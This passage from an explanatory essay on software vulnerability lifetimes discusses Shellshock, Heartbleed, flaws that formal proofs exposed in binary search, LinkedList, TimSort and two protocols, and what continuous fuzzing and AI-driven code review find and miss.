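Shellshock's lifetime can reasonably be put at 25 years, if we count all the time the flawed code was in bash, or about 21, if we count only the time strangers could reach it through web servers. This resembles the cases where one commit introduces a harmless flaw and a later one exposes it. But here the exposing change happened outside bash, so searching bash's history could never find that change.

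The same can happen whenever a program gets new users or a new use. A file converter that only handled its owner's files becomes a target when a company puts it behind an upload page. Its developers may not have changed the code and may not know about the upload page. Someone has to check whether the old code's assumptions still hold in the new setting, but both the converter's developers and the company's can easily overlook this.

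Log4Shell is different because outsiders could send text to the dangerous lookup from the start. In 2016, people learned more about how to attack such lookups. A reviewer could have approved the code in good faith in 2014, but that review would have been out of date two years later.

These changes also limit how much a good record reveals about a program's security. Bash's four years of use before CGI provided no evidence of how it would handle hostile text from the web. The 21 years after CGI provided some, but only when visitors sent unusual text and somebody noticed the result.

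### "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow"

The programmer Eric Raymond made this claim in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, a 1997 essay on open-source software development. In a fuller and more careful version, he argued that with enough testers and fellow developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost any problem and somebody will see how to fix it. People who only use a program do not count as eyeballs in this sense.

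Far more people used these three programs than read their code. Millions relied on OpenSSL, often without knowing it, but only two people are known to have examined the heartbeat code before its release. OpenSSL had one full-time developer. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that raised money for the project, told CNN that all the developers together did the work of about two full-time people. Customers paid for new features, but nobody paid for code reviews. The project received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

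The Register put the size of OpenSSL at 429,699 lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,150 hours to read it carefully once, more than a working year. Nobody kept a similar count of readers for bash or Log4j, but a single volunteer led bash's development and a small group maintained Log4j.

Marquess defended the saying to *Communications of the ACM* by stressing the word "enough", since public code does no good if nobody has the time or motivation to read it. That is a fair reading of Raymond, but it makes the claim nearly impossible to refute, because any bug that stays hidden can be blamed on too few readers. In practice, people rely on the claim that popular open-source code will attract enough readers by itself, and in these three cases it did not.

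Adding reviewers also helps less when they share the same assumptions. If ten reviewers each had an independent 30 per cent chance of spotting a flaw, all ten would miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. But if all ten assume that a shell's variables come from a trusted user, they are likely to miss the same flaw, and another ten with that assumption would add little. The static analysers that all missed Heartbleed had the same problem. The software engineer Robert Glass listed Raymond's saying among the fallacies in his book *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003), partly because extra reviewers soon stop finding many new bugs.

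Raymond's claim fits these cases better once a flaw is public. Within days of the first Shellshock announcement, outsiders had shown that the official fix was inadequate, found related flaws and written a better fix. Mehta, too, could read OpenSSL's code only because it was public. The cases suggest that having many readers makes a known bug easier to understand and fix, but they give little reason to expect that many people will read the code before the bug is known.

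None of this shows that closed code would have been safer, and the RAND study found no clear difference between open and closed code. An essay in *ACM Queue* proposes addressing neglected code by having about a dozen companies share the cost of keeping a good programmer on one project full time.

### What famous cases can show about frequency

People remember these flaws because they were serious, widespread and easy to explain. That makes them a poor sample of vulnerabilities in general, and the average of their three lifetimes would not be a good estimate of how long vulnerabilities usually last. Heartbleed, which is famous for the damage it could do rather than for its age, lasted 828 days from commit to fix, about a third of the median that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for OpenSSL. Shellshock lasted far longer than most known flaws in any project.

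These three cases cannot show how often missing checks hide in popular libraries, or how often an old feature becomes dangerous in a new setting. To estimate that, one would also need to count the similar features that turned out to be safe, the flaws that developers caught before release, and the flaws that nobody has found yet. The cases also do not show that open-source code is unusually prone to famous flaws, because one could compile a similar list from Windows.

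Shellshock does show, however, that a serious flaw in a program used on millions of machines can stay hidden for more than 20 years. Heartbleed shows that a simple, well-known type of mistake can get past a reviewer and the leading commercial analysers. To find out how common such failures are, researchers have to choose the code before they know whether it contains a flaw, then examine all of it with a method that does not depend on anyone having noticed a problem.

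## Bugs in textbook algorithms and standard libraries found by proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that code meets a written specification. Because the proof must cover every permitted input, attempting it can expose a flaw that has never caused a failure. This has happened in standard libraries and in published algorithms that people had already argued were correct.

### How a failed proof points to a bug

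A program that sells a theatre's 100 seats, for example, must never let the number of free seats fall below zero. A condition like this, which must stay true while the program runs, is called an invariant. To prove it, one shows that it holds at the start and that no operation can break it. Selling one seat is safe because the program first checks that at least one is free. But if it makes the same check before selling a pair, the proof fails, because a sale with one seat left would leave −1. The failed step also shows how to trigger the bug, by selling 99 single seats and then a pair.

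A failed proof does not always mean a bug. If the theatre sold seats only in pairs, the proof would fail at the same step, even though the number of free seats would always be even and therefore never 1. The proof would need a stronger condition, that the number is even and not negative. *How to Make Chord Correct* (2015) calls an invariant inductive if one can prove that every step preserves it, knowing only that it held before the step. Such an invariant usually combines several conditions that are too weak on their own. When a proof gets stuck, somebody has to work out whether the mistake is in the code, the stated condition or the attempted proof.

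### Binary search and 32-bit numbers

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating this with the other half. Two variables, `low` and `high`, mark the ends of the part still to be searched. The usual code for finding the middle looks harmless:

```java
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

In Java, an `int` has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. A larger sum wraps round to a negative number. Suppose a list has 1.5 billion items and the value being sought is in the upper half. After the first step, `low` is 750,000,000 and `high` is 1,499,999,999. Their sum should be 2,249,999,999, but the program gets −2,044,967,297 and halves it to −1,022,483,648. No item has a negative position, so the program stops with an error. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` gives the correct midpoint, 1,124,999,999, because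 no intermediate result is larger than `high`.

Jon Bentley used binary search to teach careful reasoning about programs in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*. According to *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006), he proved his version correct and then tested it, but it contained this bug. His argument may be older than the book, because his column *Writing Correct Programs* appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in December 1983. Bentley described the line as setting the middle to the average of the two ends, rounded down, which is true for mathematical integers but not always for 32-bit integers.

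Bloch had written the same line for Java's standard library. It stayed there for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program and Sun, the company behind Java, received a report. An earlier proof had not revealed the bug. It occurs only with a list of about a billion items, which was inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006. As with bash, the old code became dangerous because people began to use it under new conditions.

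Bloch concludes that programmers must test a program as well as prove it correct. But only a test with an enormous list would have caught this bug, while a proof that accounted for the 32-bit limit would have failed at the faulty line. Bloch's first correction for C was also unsafe, because it added two signed numbers and the C standard does not define the result if the sum overflows. A reader pointed this out, and Bloch replaced the correction in February 2008, 20 months after publishing it.

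### A list with a negative length

In *Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY*, Hiep, Maathuis and colleagues (2019) examined `LinkedList`, a class that has been part of Java since 1998. They used KeY, a tool for proving Java programs correct under Java's actual 32-bit arithmetic. `LinkedList` links each item to its neighbours, so the list can grow as long as memory allows. It stores the number of items in an `int` called `size`, which increases by one with each new item.

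The researchers turned the written documentation into exact conditions and tried to prove that the code met them. They found that `size` stops matching the true length at 2³¹ items, when it overflows from 2,147,483,647 to −2,147,483,648. They used this to write tests that made the code fail. Asking for the first item caused an error, although the item was still there. Sorting the list failed because the program tried to create an array of negative length. With 2³² items, the count returned to zero and the last item had position −1. Java uses −1 to mean that an item is absent, so checking whether the list contained its last item returned false. The overflow breaks 22 of the 25 methods that every Java list is supposed to provide.

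The flaw was 21 years old, but it could have caused failures for at most 17 of those years, because until 2002 Java could address no more than 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for such a list. In 2019, the simplest of the tests still needed 65 gigabytes and the largest 167. People had reported 877 bugs in the library's collection classes over the years, so the flaw did not survive for lack of attention to this part of Java.

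Part of the problem is in the specification. Java's rules for lists require each item's position to fit in an `int`, and one method must copy the whole list into an array, which cannot hold 2³¹ items. No code could satisfy these rules for a list of 2³¹ or more items, so Hiep and colleagues wrote a version that refuses new items once it is full, and proved properties of that version instead.

### TimSort: a rule that the code did not keep

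Their work followed an earlier attempt to verify TimSort, a sorting algorithm that Tim Peters designed for Python in 2002 and that Java later adopted. TimSort finds runs, which are stretches of the input already in order, and merges them. It keeps the lengths of the unmerged runs on a stack, with the newest at the top.

To keep the stack short, each run should be longer than the one above it and longer than the two above it combined. The lengths then grow towards the bottom at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers, so the 40 places that Java reserved are enough for the largest array it allows.

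After adding a run, the original code checked the rule only for the three runs at the top. Here is what happens when a run of 30 arrives:

| Step | Stack, bottom to top | What the code finds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new run | 120, 80, 25, 20 | The rule holds everywhere |
| Add 30 | 120, 80, 25, 20, 30 | 25 is less than 20 + 30 |
| Merge 25 and 20 | 120, 80, 45, 30 | 80 is more than 45 + 30, and 45 is more than 30, so it stops |

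But 120 is less than 80 + 45. The merge produced a longer run, which broke the rule one place below the runs that the code checked.

De Gouw and de Boer (2015), in *Fixing the Sorting Algorithm for Android, Java and Python*, report that they could not prove TimSort correct because it was broken. They had already used KeY to prove two simpler sorting programs correct and wanted a harder challenge. They found the problem in an afternoon, just by writing down precisely what had to hold. KeY's proof of the original code got stuck at the same place, on a case where the rule held for the top three runs but failed for the fourth, which nothing in the program ruled out. This case also suggested the repair, checking the fourth run as well.

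TimSort still sorted correctly when the rule was broken, so to make it crash, the researchers had to overfill the stack. They worked backwards from the worst possible stack to a sequence of run lengths, then built an array of zeros with a one at the end of each run. For instance, lengths of 2, 3 and 4 give 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1. An array of 67,108,864 items built this way needed 41 places on the stack, one more than Java had reserved. Ordinary data is very unlikely to have this structure, but an attacker could construct such an array.

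ERCIM News' *Java bug fixed with formal methods* notes that the bug had been known since 2013 but never correctly fixed. After it was first reported, Java's developers enlarged the stack for medium-sized arrays from 19 places to 24, which prevented crashes for those arrays but not for very large ones. The attempted proof showed that this repair was insufficient and led the researchers to the same flaw in Python, where it had been since 2002.

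### Python and Java repair it differently

Peters (2015) opened an issue for Python on 24 February 2015. He gave it low priority because Python reserves a much larger stack, which no machine had enough memory to overflow, but he still wanted the code fixed. Peterson (2015) fixed it the next day in *fix merge_collapse to actually maintain the invariant it purports to*, which added two lines and removed one.

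The researchers suggested two fixes in *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on worst case long arrays*, a report to OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java. The developers could enlarge the stack from 40 places to 49 or change the code so that it kept the rule. They chose the larger stack. In OpenJDK's *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on arrays longer than 1073741824* (2015), a reviewer asked where the number 49 had come from and how anyone knew it was big enough.

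It came from an argument that the researchers had worked out by hand and thought too intricate to check with KeY. A central step was to show that the rule can never fail at two neighbouring places in the stack. Three years later, Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018), in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, found that it can. Runs of 109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7, 26, 2 and 27 leave this stack:

109, 83, 56, 28, 27

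Here 109 is less than 83 + 56, and 83 is less than 56 + 28. The hand proof relied on the assumption that the lower of two merged runs must be longer than the one above it. That assumption is false, because TimSort merges a run of 25 with a run of 31 above it while building this stack.

Auger and colleagues then constructed an array that needs 50 places on the stack to sort, one more than Java had. They calculated that a safe stack might need as many as 86 if the code did not keep the intended rule. Peters had warned in 2015 that it was hard to work out the right stack size without that rule. Java's developers changed the code to keep the rule in versions 11.0.1 and 12, after the group's OpenJDK report, *Execution error in Java's Timsort*.

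The error was in the part that nobody had checked by machine. The researchers' KeY proof concerned the version of TimSort that keeps the rule, so Auger and colleagues' discovery did not affect it. The case is evidence that machine-checked proofs are valuable, and that people can easily extend their trust in such a proof to an accompanying claim that was not machine-checked.

### Two protocols that people believed correct

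A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, and a mistake in one affects every program that follows it faithfully. Needham and Schroeder published theirs in 1978 to let two computers confirm each other's identity. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only its owner can read. Once Alice and Bob have each other's public keys, they exchange three messages:

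1. Alice sends Bob her name and a new random number, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob returns her number and adds one of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Only Alice can decrypt the second message, so Bob takes the return of his number as proof that he is talking to her. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed that he can be wrong. Suppose Alice starts an ordinary session with Mallory, a legitimate but dishonest user of the network. Mallory decrypts her first message and sends the same name and number to Bob, encrypted for him. Bob's reply is encrypted for Alice, so Mallory cannot read it. He passes it on to Alice, who is expecting a message of this form from him. She decrypts Bob's number and returns it encrypted for Mallory, who can then send it to Bob and complete the exchange as Alice. If Bob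 is a bank, Mallory may be able to order a payment from her account.

Bob can prevent the attack by including his own name in the second message, because Alice would then see that it had not come from Mallory. The flaw had lasted 17 years, during which somebody published an incorrect proof of the protocol. The attack begins when Alice chooses to contact the intruder, so an analysis that assumed all intruders were outsiders could not have found it.

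Lowe's original note is three pages long and mentions no tool. *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* reproduces the attack with a model checker, a program that searches every possible sequence of events in a small model. The intruder in Lowe's model could intercept and replay messages, and forge new ones from anything he had learned. The model checker found no attack on the repaired protocol with one Alice and one Bob, each taking part in a single exchange. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one. The result for larger systems therefore depends on a proof that no machine had checked, as Java's choice of 49 did, although nothing in Lowe's paper suggests that his proof is wrong.

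Chord is a protocol for finding data spread over many computers without a central directory. Each computer keeps pointers to others, and these pointers form a ring. Computers may join or fail at any time, so the protocol has to repair the ring. The 2001 paper that introduced Chord listed "provable correctness" among the protocol's features. The paper was for several years the fourth most cited in computer science, and won an award for lasting influence in 2011.

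In *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces*, Zave (2016) reports that the claim was false. She described the protocol in the formal language Alloy and used its analyser to search small networks for failures. None of the seven properties that Chord's designers had called invariants always held, even under the designers' own assumptions. Four of the seven are necessary for the protocol to work. For example, there must be exactly one ring, because the protocol cannot rejoin two separate rings, and their members would lose contact permanently.

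Critics replied that every programmer who implements Chord fixes these flaws, or that the flaws hardly ever matter in practice. Zave answers the first objection with a published implementation that still contained some of them. Her answer to the second is weaker, because she cites reports of unreliable implementations and notes that failures in such systems are hard to diagnose, but does not trace any real failure to these flaws. The flaws disprove the original claim, but how much trouble they caused is unknown.

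Zave also produced a corrected protocol that is as efficient as the original, with two proofs. One is an informal argument for networks of any size, and the other is an automated check of small networks that guards against human error in the first. According to *It Takes a Village* (2025), the corrected protocol has the properties the designers had claimed, but those properties bear no resemblance to the invariant the proof depends on. The designers had therefore listed sensible goals without finding the condition that would have let them prove the protocol met them. Zave reports that developers at Amazon said the discovery of Chord's flaws had persuaded them that formal methods could be useful for real distributed systems.

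### How long the flaws lasted

| Flaw | Published or released | Exposed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search in Bentley's book | 1986 | 2006 | 20 |
| Binary search in Java | About 1997 | 2006 | About 9 |
| `LinkedList` in Java | 1998 | 2019 | 21 |
| TimSort in Python | 2002 | 2015 | 13 |
| Needham–Schroeder | 1978 | 1995 | 17 |
| Chord | 2001 | By 2015 | At most 14 |

Most of these periods are several times the four-year average that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for vulnerabilities, but the comparison is unfair because researchers tend to pick well-known algorithms for this kind of work. An algorithm usually needs years to become well known, so a flaw that they find in a well-known one is likely to be old.

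The times these flaws stayed hidden are also not directly comparable, because some flaws were much harder to trigger than others. The flaws in binary search and `LinkedList` needed more data than early computers could hold, and Python's TimSort could not have crashed on any machine that existed in 2015. No realistic set of tests would have included inputs that large. An attacker could have exploited the flaw in Needham–Schroeder from the start, with only three short messages and a dishonest participant.

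Like the famous vulnerabilities, these cases are too selective a sample to show how often an attempted proof finds a bug. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues found no bug in Java's other main sorting program, a version of quicksort, and proved it correct. An invariant stated in the source code was false, but this did no harm because the program did not depend on it, whereas the size of TimSort's stack depended on a false invariant.

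### What the proofs left out

A proof shows that code meets its specification under certain assumptions, any of which can be wrong. Bentley's proof assumed whole numbers of unlimited size. Lowe explicitly excluded attacks that exploit weaknesses in the encryption. Either proof would still be valid for the system it describes, but the system a user runs might not satisfy the proof's assumptions.

Hiep and colleagues assumed that comparing two objects always finishes and changes nothing. They acknowledge that this is not true of all Java classes, and `LinkedList` itself is an exception. If a list contains itself, comparing it with a similar list can keep repeating until the program crashes. They left this problem aside because Java's documentation warns of it. They also left out several inherited methods and the features that save a list to a file or let a program inspect its own code.

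The TimSort proof was incomplete too. It showed that 15 of the 17 methods met their specifications, which ruled out the crash. KeY took more than two million steps, about 5,000 of which needed human help, and the researchers wrote 460 lines of specification for 928 lines of code. The other two methods merge two runs into one. Each has over 100 lines, with nested loops and many possible paths, and KeY ran out of memory analyzing the paths.

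## What continuous fuzzing finds and misses

Fuzzing can handle far larger programs than formal verification because it does not try to account for every input. A fuzzer runs the program on as many inputs as it can and reports the ones that cause failures, so it can miss defects that only untried inputs would trigger.

### How a fuzzer gets past the first check

Purely random input rarely reaches much of a program's code. Suppose a program reads image files and rejects any that don't start with the four bytes `IMG1`. A random file has a 1 in 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) chance of passing, so random testing would run little except the code that rejects bad files.

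Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer record which parts of the program each input runs. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe the procedure as a loop:

1. Start with a collection of sample inputs and record the code they reach.
2. Pick one input and change it slightly, for instance by flipping a bit.
3. Run the program on the changed input.
4. If the run ends in an error, report the bug and the input that caused it.
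5. If there was no error but the input reached new code, add it to the collection.
6. Go back to step 2 until the time runs out.

If the image program checks its four bytes one at a time, a file that starts with `I` gets one comparison further than other files. The fuzzer keeps that file and makes further changes to it. If each change sets one of the four bytes to a random value, and the fuzzer always works from its best file so far, it needs about 1,000 tries per byte, or 4,000 in all.

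The fuzzer also needs a way to detect that a run went wrong, so developers build the program with sanitizers. AddressSanitizer, which exposed Heartbleed in Böck's test, catches both reads and writes outside a buffer. Other sanitizers catch arithmetic overflows, data races and the use of uninitialized memory.

### Code that no driver reaches

A fuzzer produces only strings of bytes. Somebody has to write a driver, also called a harness or fuzz target, which passes those bytes to the code under test in a form it accepts. This would be enough for `store_name`, the function that wrongly accepts names of exactly 32 characters:

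```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    store_name((const char *)data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

libFuzzer calls the driver again and again with new bytes. When it tries 32 of them, AddressSanitizer stops the program at the zero byte written past the end of the buffer. But this driver calls only `store_name`. If the same library has a faulty function for deleting names, the fuzzer could run for ten years without executing a line of it. Drivers for real libraries work the same way. The one for the image library libpng, according to *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), loads and processes the PNG files that the fuzzer generates.

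Since 2016 Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that fuzzes widely used open-source projects. The developers supply the drivers, and by default OSS-Fuzz rebuilds each project once a day and fuzzes the new version. By August 2025 it covered 1,320 projects, according to *Raise or Check?* (2026), and had helped developers find and fix tens of thousands of bugs.

Running more fuzzing sessions does not by itself test more of a project's code. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.12 million sessions in 878 projects. The median correlation within a project between the number of sessions and the share of code reached was 0.006, which is practically zero. In the encryption library mbedtls, the code grew steadily over 2,247 coverage reports while the number of lines the fuzzer ran hardly changed, so the share of code tested kept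 falling.

Shirai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that continuous fuzzing steadily increases coverage, because median coverage across all projects rises with the number of sessions. But fewer projects have data for the later sessions, and those that do joined early and may simply have better drivers. Shirai and colleagues also cite Gao and colleagues, who blamed driver design for 61.7 per cent of the obstacles that stop coverage from growing.

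### Five days or 324 days

Ding and Le Goues analysed 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had found in 316 projects by October 2020. The median time from introduction to detection was five days. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) gives a median of 324 days from introduction to fix, based on 44,102 reports from 562 projects. Developers responded to a report within a median of two days, so slow repairs don't explain the gap.

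The two teams dated the introduction of a bug differently. Ding and Le Goues relied on ClusterFuzz, which runs the fuzzers for OSS-Fuzz. When ClusterFuzz finds an input that causes an error, it tries that input on earlier versions to narrow down when the program began to fail. It can test only versions it has built, so it cannot establish the true age of a bug that existed before the project joined OSS-Fuzz. Keller and colleagues used SZZ, which can trace a line of code back to long before anyone fuzzed it. Their dates are subject to the usual SZZ errors and cover only 8,114 of the reports.

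The five days are therefore a fair estimate of how soon fuzzers find a new bug in code they already test. The 324 days also include old bugs found when fuzzing began or when somebody added a driver. Keller and colleagues found that 47 per cent of the bugs they could date were older than the project's first OSS-Fuzz report. This share is slightly too high because the bug in the first report always counts as old, but such bugs make up at most 562 of the 3,813 old bugs. A 2021 study by Zhu and colleagues, which Shirai and colleagues cite, attributed 77 per cent of fuzzer-found bugs to recent changes, so the split between old and new is uncertain.

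Bug reports are most common in the first sessions, when fuzzing works through the backlog. In Shirai and colleagues' data, 36 per cent of projects had a bug report from their first session and 20 per cent from their second. By the 26th session the share was below 5 per cent, and afterwards it stayed around 2.2 per cent. At one session a day, that means new reports on about eight days a year for the average project.

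Earlier fuzzing can leave many security problems undiscovered. ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick, two image-processing programs, had both been through extensive fuzzing and audits before they joined OSS-Fuzz in the winter of 2017–18. Gaynor recalls in *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* that the service was finding security problems within hours, and it eventually found more than 425.

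### What a falling number of reports means

Keller and colleagues fitted a straight line to the number of reports each project received over time. The line sloped downwards in 94.6 per cent of the projects. When they removed bugs older than the start of fuzzing, it sloped downwards in only 51.9 per cent, about what would be expected with no general trend. Most of the decline therefore came from working through old bugs. A team could mistake such a decline for a drop in new mistakes, even though it is making them as often as before.

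A quiet period may also end abruptly. Ding and Le Goues found that many projects had long stretches with few reports, followed by bursts. They suggest that the way fuzzers search causes some of this pattern, because one input that reaches new code can help the fuzzer reach much more. ClusterFuzz adds to the effect by giving more machine time to drivers that are reaching new code. Shirai and colleagues found that coverage, the share of code reached, had changed in about 80 per cent of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 39 per cent of those that found none. Coverage probably falls after large additions to the code, so a change in either direction suggests there is something new to test.

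### A test on old Linux vulnerabilities

Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzing to raise the average age of fixed vulnerabilities at first, as fuzzers exposed very old flaws, and then to lower it considerably, as they caught new ones quickly. The researchers looked for this pattern in Linux, where syzkaller, Google's fuzzer for operating-system kernels, came into use around 2016. Because fuzzers mostly target memory errors, the researchers compared the ages of memory-related vulnerabilities with those of all the others, by year of fix up to 2020. Both groups followed much the same trend, with no sign of the expected rise and fall.

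One explanation they offer is that the initial rise is not over, because new tools keep reaching old code. Four of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities with known origins were memory errors in Linux that lasted more than 13 years. Two of these were in the code for USB devices, and syzkaller found both. The researcher Andrey Konovalov reported a batch of USB flaws in 2017 and another when he resumed the work in 2019. A separate tool, USBFuzz, found more in kernel versions that others had already fuzzed extensively.

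The other explanation is that most bugs fuzzers find never get a CVE, often because developers fix them before the next release or cannot tell whether they matter for security. Kernel developers have fixed more than 3,000 bugs found by syzkaller, most of them without a CVE. Ding and Le Goues could link only 98 OSS-Fuzz bug reports to a CVE, although OSS-Fuzz classifies about a fifth of its finds as security-related.

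This second point makes the test much less informative. Suppose developers add 100 vulnerabilities a year, and fuzzing catches 80 of them within a week, without a CVE. The remaining 20 may be just as old when found as they would have been without fuzzing. A study of CVEs would then show no improvement, because it would leave out the other 80. The comparison group was also subject to fuzzing, since syzkaller can find race conditions too.

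The test therefore gives no evidence that fuzzing shortened the lives of Linux vulnerabilities, but it could easily have missed a large effect. Qu's figures weakly support such an effect, because bugs in the two kernel areas with dedicated fuzzing have shorter lives than average, but those areas also differ from the rest of the kernel in other ways. Keller and colleagues note that their figure of 324 days is shorter than the 438 days Li and Paxson found for security bugs. This comparison is no stronger, because the two studies cover different projects and different kinds of bug.

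### Why each further bug costs more

Böhme and Falk (2020) found in *Fuzzing* that adding machines works poorly when a fuzzer stops finding bugs. Doubling the number of machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but finding linearly more bugs in the same time requires exponentially more machines.

An invented program with six bugs shows how this can happen. One input in 1,000 triggers the first bug, one in 10,000 the second, and so on down to one in 100 million for the sixth. If *p*ᵢ is the chance that a random input triggers bug *i*, the expected number of bugs found after *n* inputs is

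*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

| Inputs tried | Expected number of bugs found |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.7 |
| 10,000,000 | 4.7 |

Each additional bug takes ten times as many inputs to find as the one before, but someone with ten times as many machines can find any particular bug again in a tenth of the time.

Böhme and Falk fuzzed almost 300 real programs, most of them from OSS-Fuzz. They simulated thousands of machines by rescaling the times of each campaign's discoveries, assuming that twice as many machines would make the same discoveries in half the time. Each doubling added about as many new crashes, vulnerabilities and covered branches as the doubling before it. Real machines lose some time coordinating their work, so more of them would be needed to get the same results.

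They illustrate the result with an imaginary case. Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million and finds five critical bugs. After Google fixes these, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most five more in a month. This is reassuring about attackers who use the same fuzzer, but it also means that many bugs could remain when the fuzzer seems to have stopped finding new ones. The case extrapolates far beyond the experiments, most of which lasted six hours. Those that counted vulnerabilities had only 25 known flaws to find.

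The law also assumes that the program, the fuzzer and the driver stay the same. If no driver reaches a bug, its *p*ᵢ is zero and extra machines cannot find it. A new driver can immediately raise that chance from zero to, say, one in a thousand.

### Drivers written by language models

Writing drivers takes time and some knowledge of the code, so Google began using language models to write them. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports that the new drivers reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 C and C++ projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 to 5,434 lines.

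The drivers exposed 26 new vulnerabilities, or about one for every 14,000 newly covered lines. One was a memory error in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google reported it on 16 September 2024, and a fix appeared a month later. The affected projects had already undergone hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. According to SC Media, Google said nobody could have found the flaws without the AI-generated drivers. A person could presumably have written an equivalent driver, but nobody had in 20 years, and running the existing ones for longer would probably not have helped.

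Later work has concentrated on producing drivers in bulk. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) tested AI-written drivers for an hour each. With the best system, HarnessAgent, 75 per cent reached the intended function and covered more of it as the fuzzing went on. Another 12.5 per cent ran but never reached it. Some drivers crashed, but the researchers checked these crashes by hand and found mistakes in the drivers rather than in the code under test. A driver that misses its target is harder to notice than one that crashes, and it can run every day, adding to the hours of fuzzing without testing anything new.

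AI agents can now write drivers for small programs quickly. In *SAFuzz* (2026), an agent wrote drivers for AI-generated solutions to 288 programming problems, most of them in under 20 seconds. A large library is harder because the driver may have to call several functions in the right order. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that decides which code to explore using OSS-Fuzz's records of the code its drivers have reached.

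### Bugs that survived years of fuzzing

A project's fuzz drivers may not reach much of its code. *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes how a GitHub security researcher found 29 vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a multimedia framework, in December 2024. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years, but GStreamer had only two active drivers, compared with 139 for OpenSSL, and they covered about 19 per cent of its code. OSS-Fuzz does not test some other projects at all because they fail to build, though their developers may believe that Google is protecting them.

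The PDF library Poppler seemed better tested, with 16 drivers and about 60 per cent coverage. Two popular document viewers that use Poppler also come with DjVuLibre, a library for an older format, which the OSS-Fuzz build left out. The researcher found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, and a colleague showed that an attacker could use it to take over a computer if the user opened a malicious file. In the image library Exiv2, vulnerabilities remained in the code that writes files because people who fuzz media software concentrate on the code that reads them.

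Even a line that the fuzzer runs often can hide a bug. GitHub describes a web server that divides by 4,312 minus a number supplied by the visitor. The fuzzer ran this line 1,910 times without finding the division by zero, which happens only if the number is exactly 4,312. If the number has 32 bits and the fuzzer chooses it at random, the chance of hitting that value in 1,910 tries is about one in two million. Coverage data can't guide the fuzzer to it, because every wrong guess runs the same code. Fuzzers similarly missed an old flaw in FFmpeg that an AI system later found. Comparing programming languages, Shirai and Nourry (2026) report a related pattern. OSS-Fuzz runs a larger share of the changed code in Python projects but takes longer to detect their bugs.

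The researcher recommends covering more than 90 per cent of the code, then guiding the fuzzer towards different values of important variables and different orders of execution. Fuzzing would still miss some bugs. The fuzzer AFL limits inputs to one megabyte, but triggering a flaw in the XML library libxml2 takes more than two gigabytes. Fuzzing would also have missed the TimSort crash, which took an array of 67 million items. Fuzzers typically stop each run after a few milliseconds to stay fast, but one Poppler bug appears only after a 32-bit counter wraps round to zero, and demonstrating it took 12 hours.

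Bugs that depend on timing are also easy to miss because they can be hard to reproduce, and ClusterFuzz usually ignores a crash that it cannot reproduce unless the crash keeps coming back. Ding and Le Goues found that reported bugs that could not be reproduced reliably took a median of 34 days to detect, compared with four days for other reported bugs. Developers had left 86 per cent of these unreliable bugs unfixed. Some were probably false alarms, such as a run that timed out because the machine was busy, but a race condition can look exactly the same. Races were the longest-lived type of bug in Qu's kernel data.

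## Old flaws found by AI systems

A fuzzer ran the web server's division line 1,910 times without trying 4,312, but anyone who reads the line can see that 4,312 is dangerous. Careful reading used to require a skilled person, and OpenSSL and bash had too few skilled readers for years. Large language models can now do some of this reading, and in 2026 they found flaws ten, twenty or more years old in well-tested programs.

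### How a language model searches code

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic searched open-source programs for flaws with its model Mythos Preview. The model runs in the coding agent Claude Code, on an isolated system that holds the program and its source code.

1. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes data from the internet gets a 5.
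2. Separate copies of the model each take one file, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy reads the code and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong.
3. It runs the program to test the hypothesis, adding debugging code if necessary, and repeats this until it has confirmed or rejected its suspicions.
4. It reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with steps for reproducing it.
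5. Another copy of the model reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and important.

People write only a short instruction that essentially asks the AI system to find a vulnerability. Giving each copy of the system a different file makes hundreds of copies less likely to report the same flaw.

In the function `store_name`, for example, a model could detect at step 2 that a 32-character name leaves no room for the zero byte, and test that length at step 3. A fuzzer has to find the right length by trial and error.

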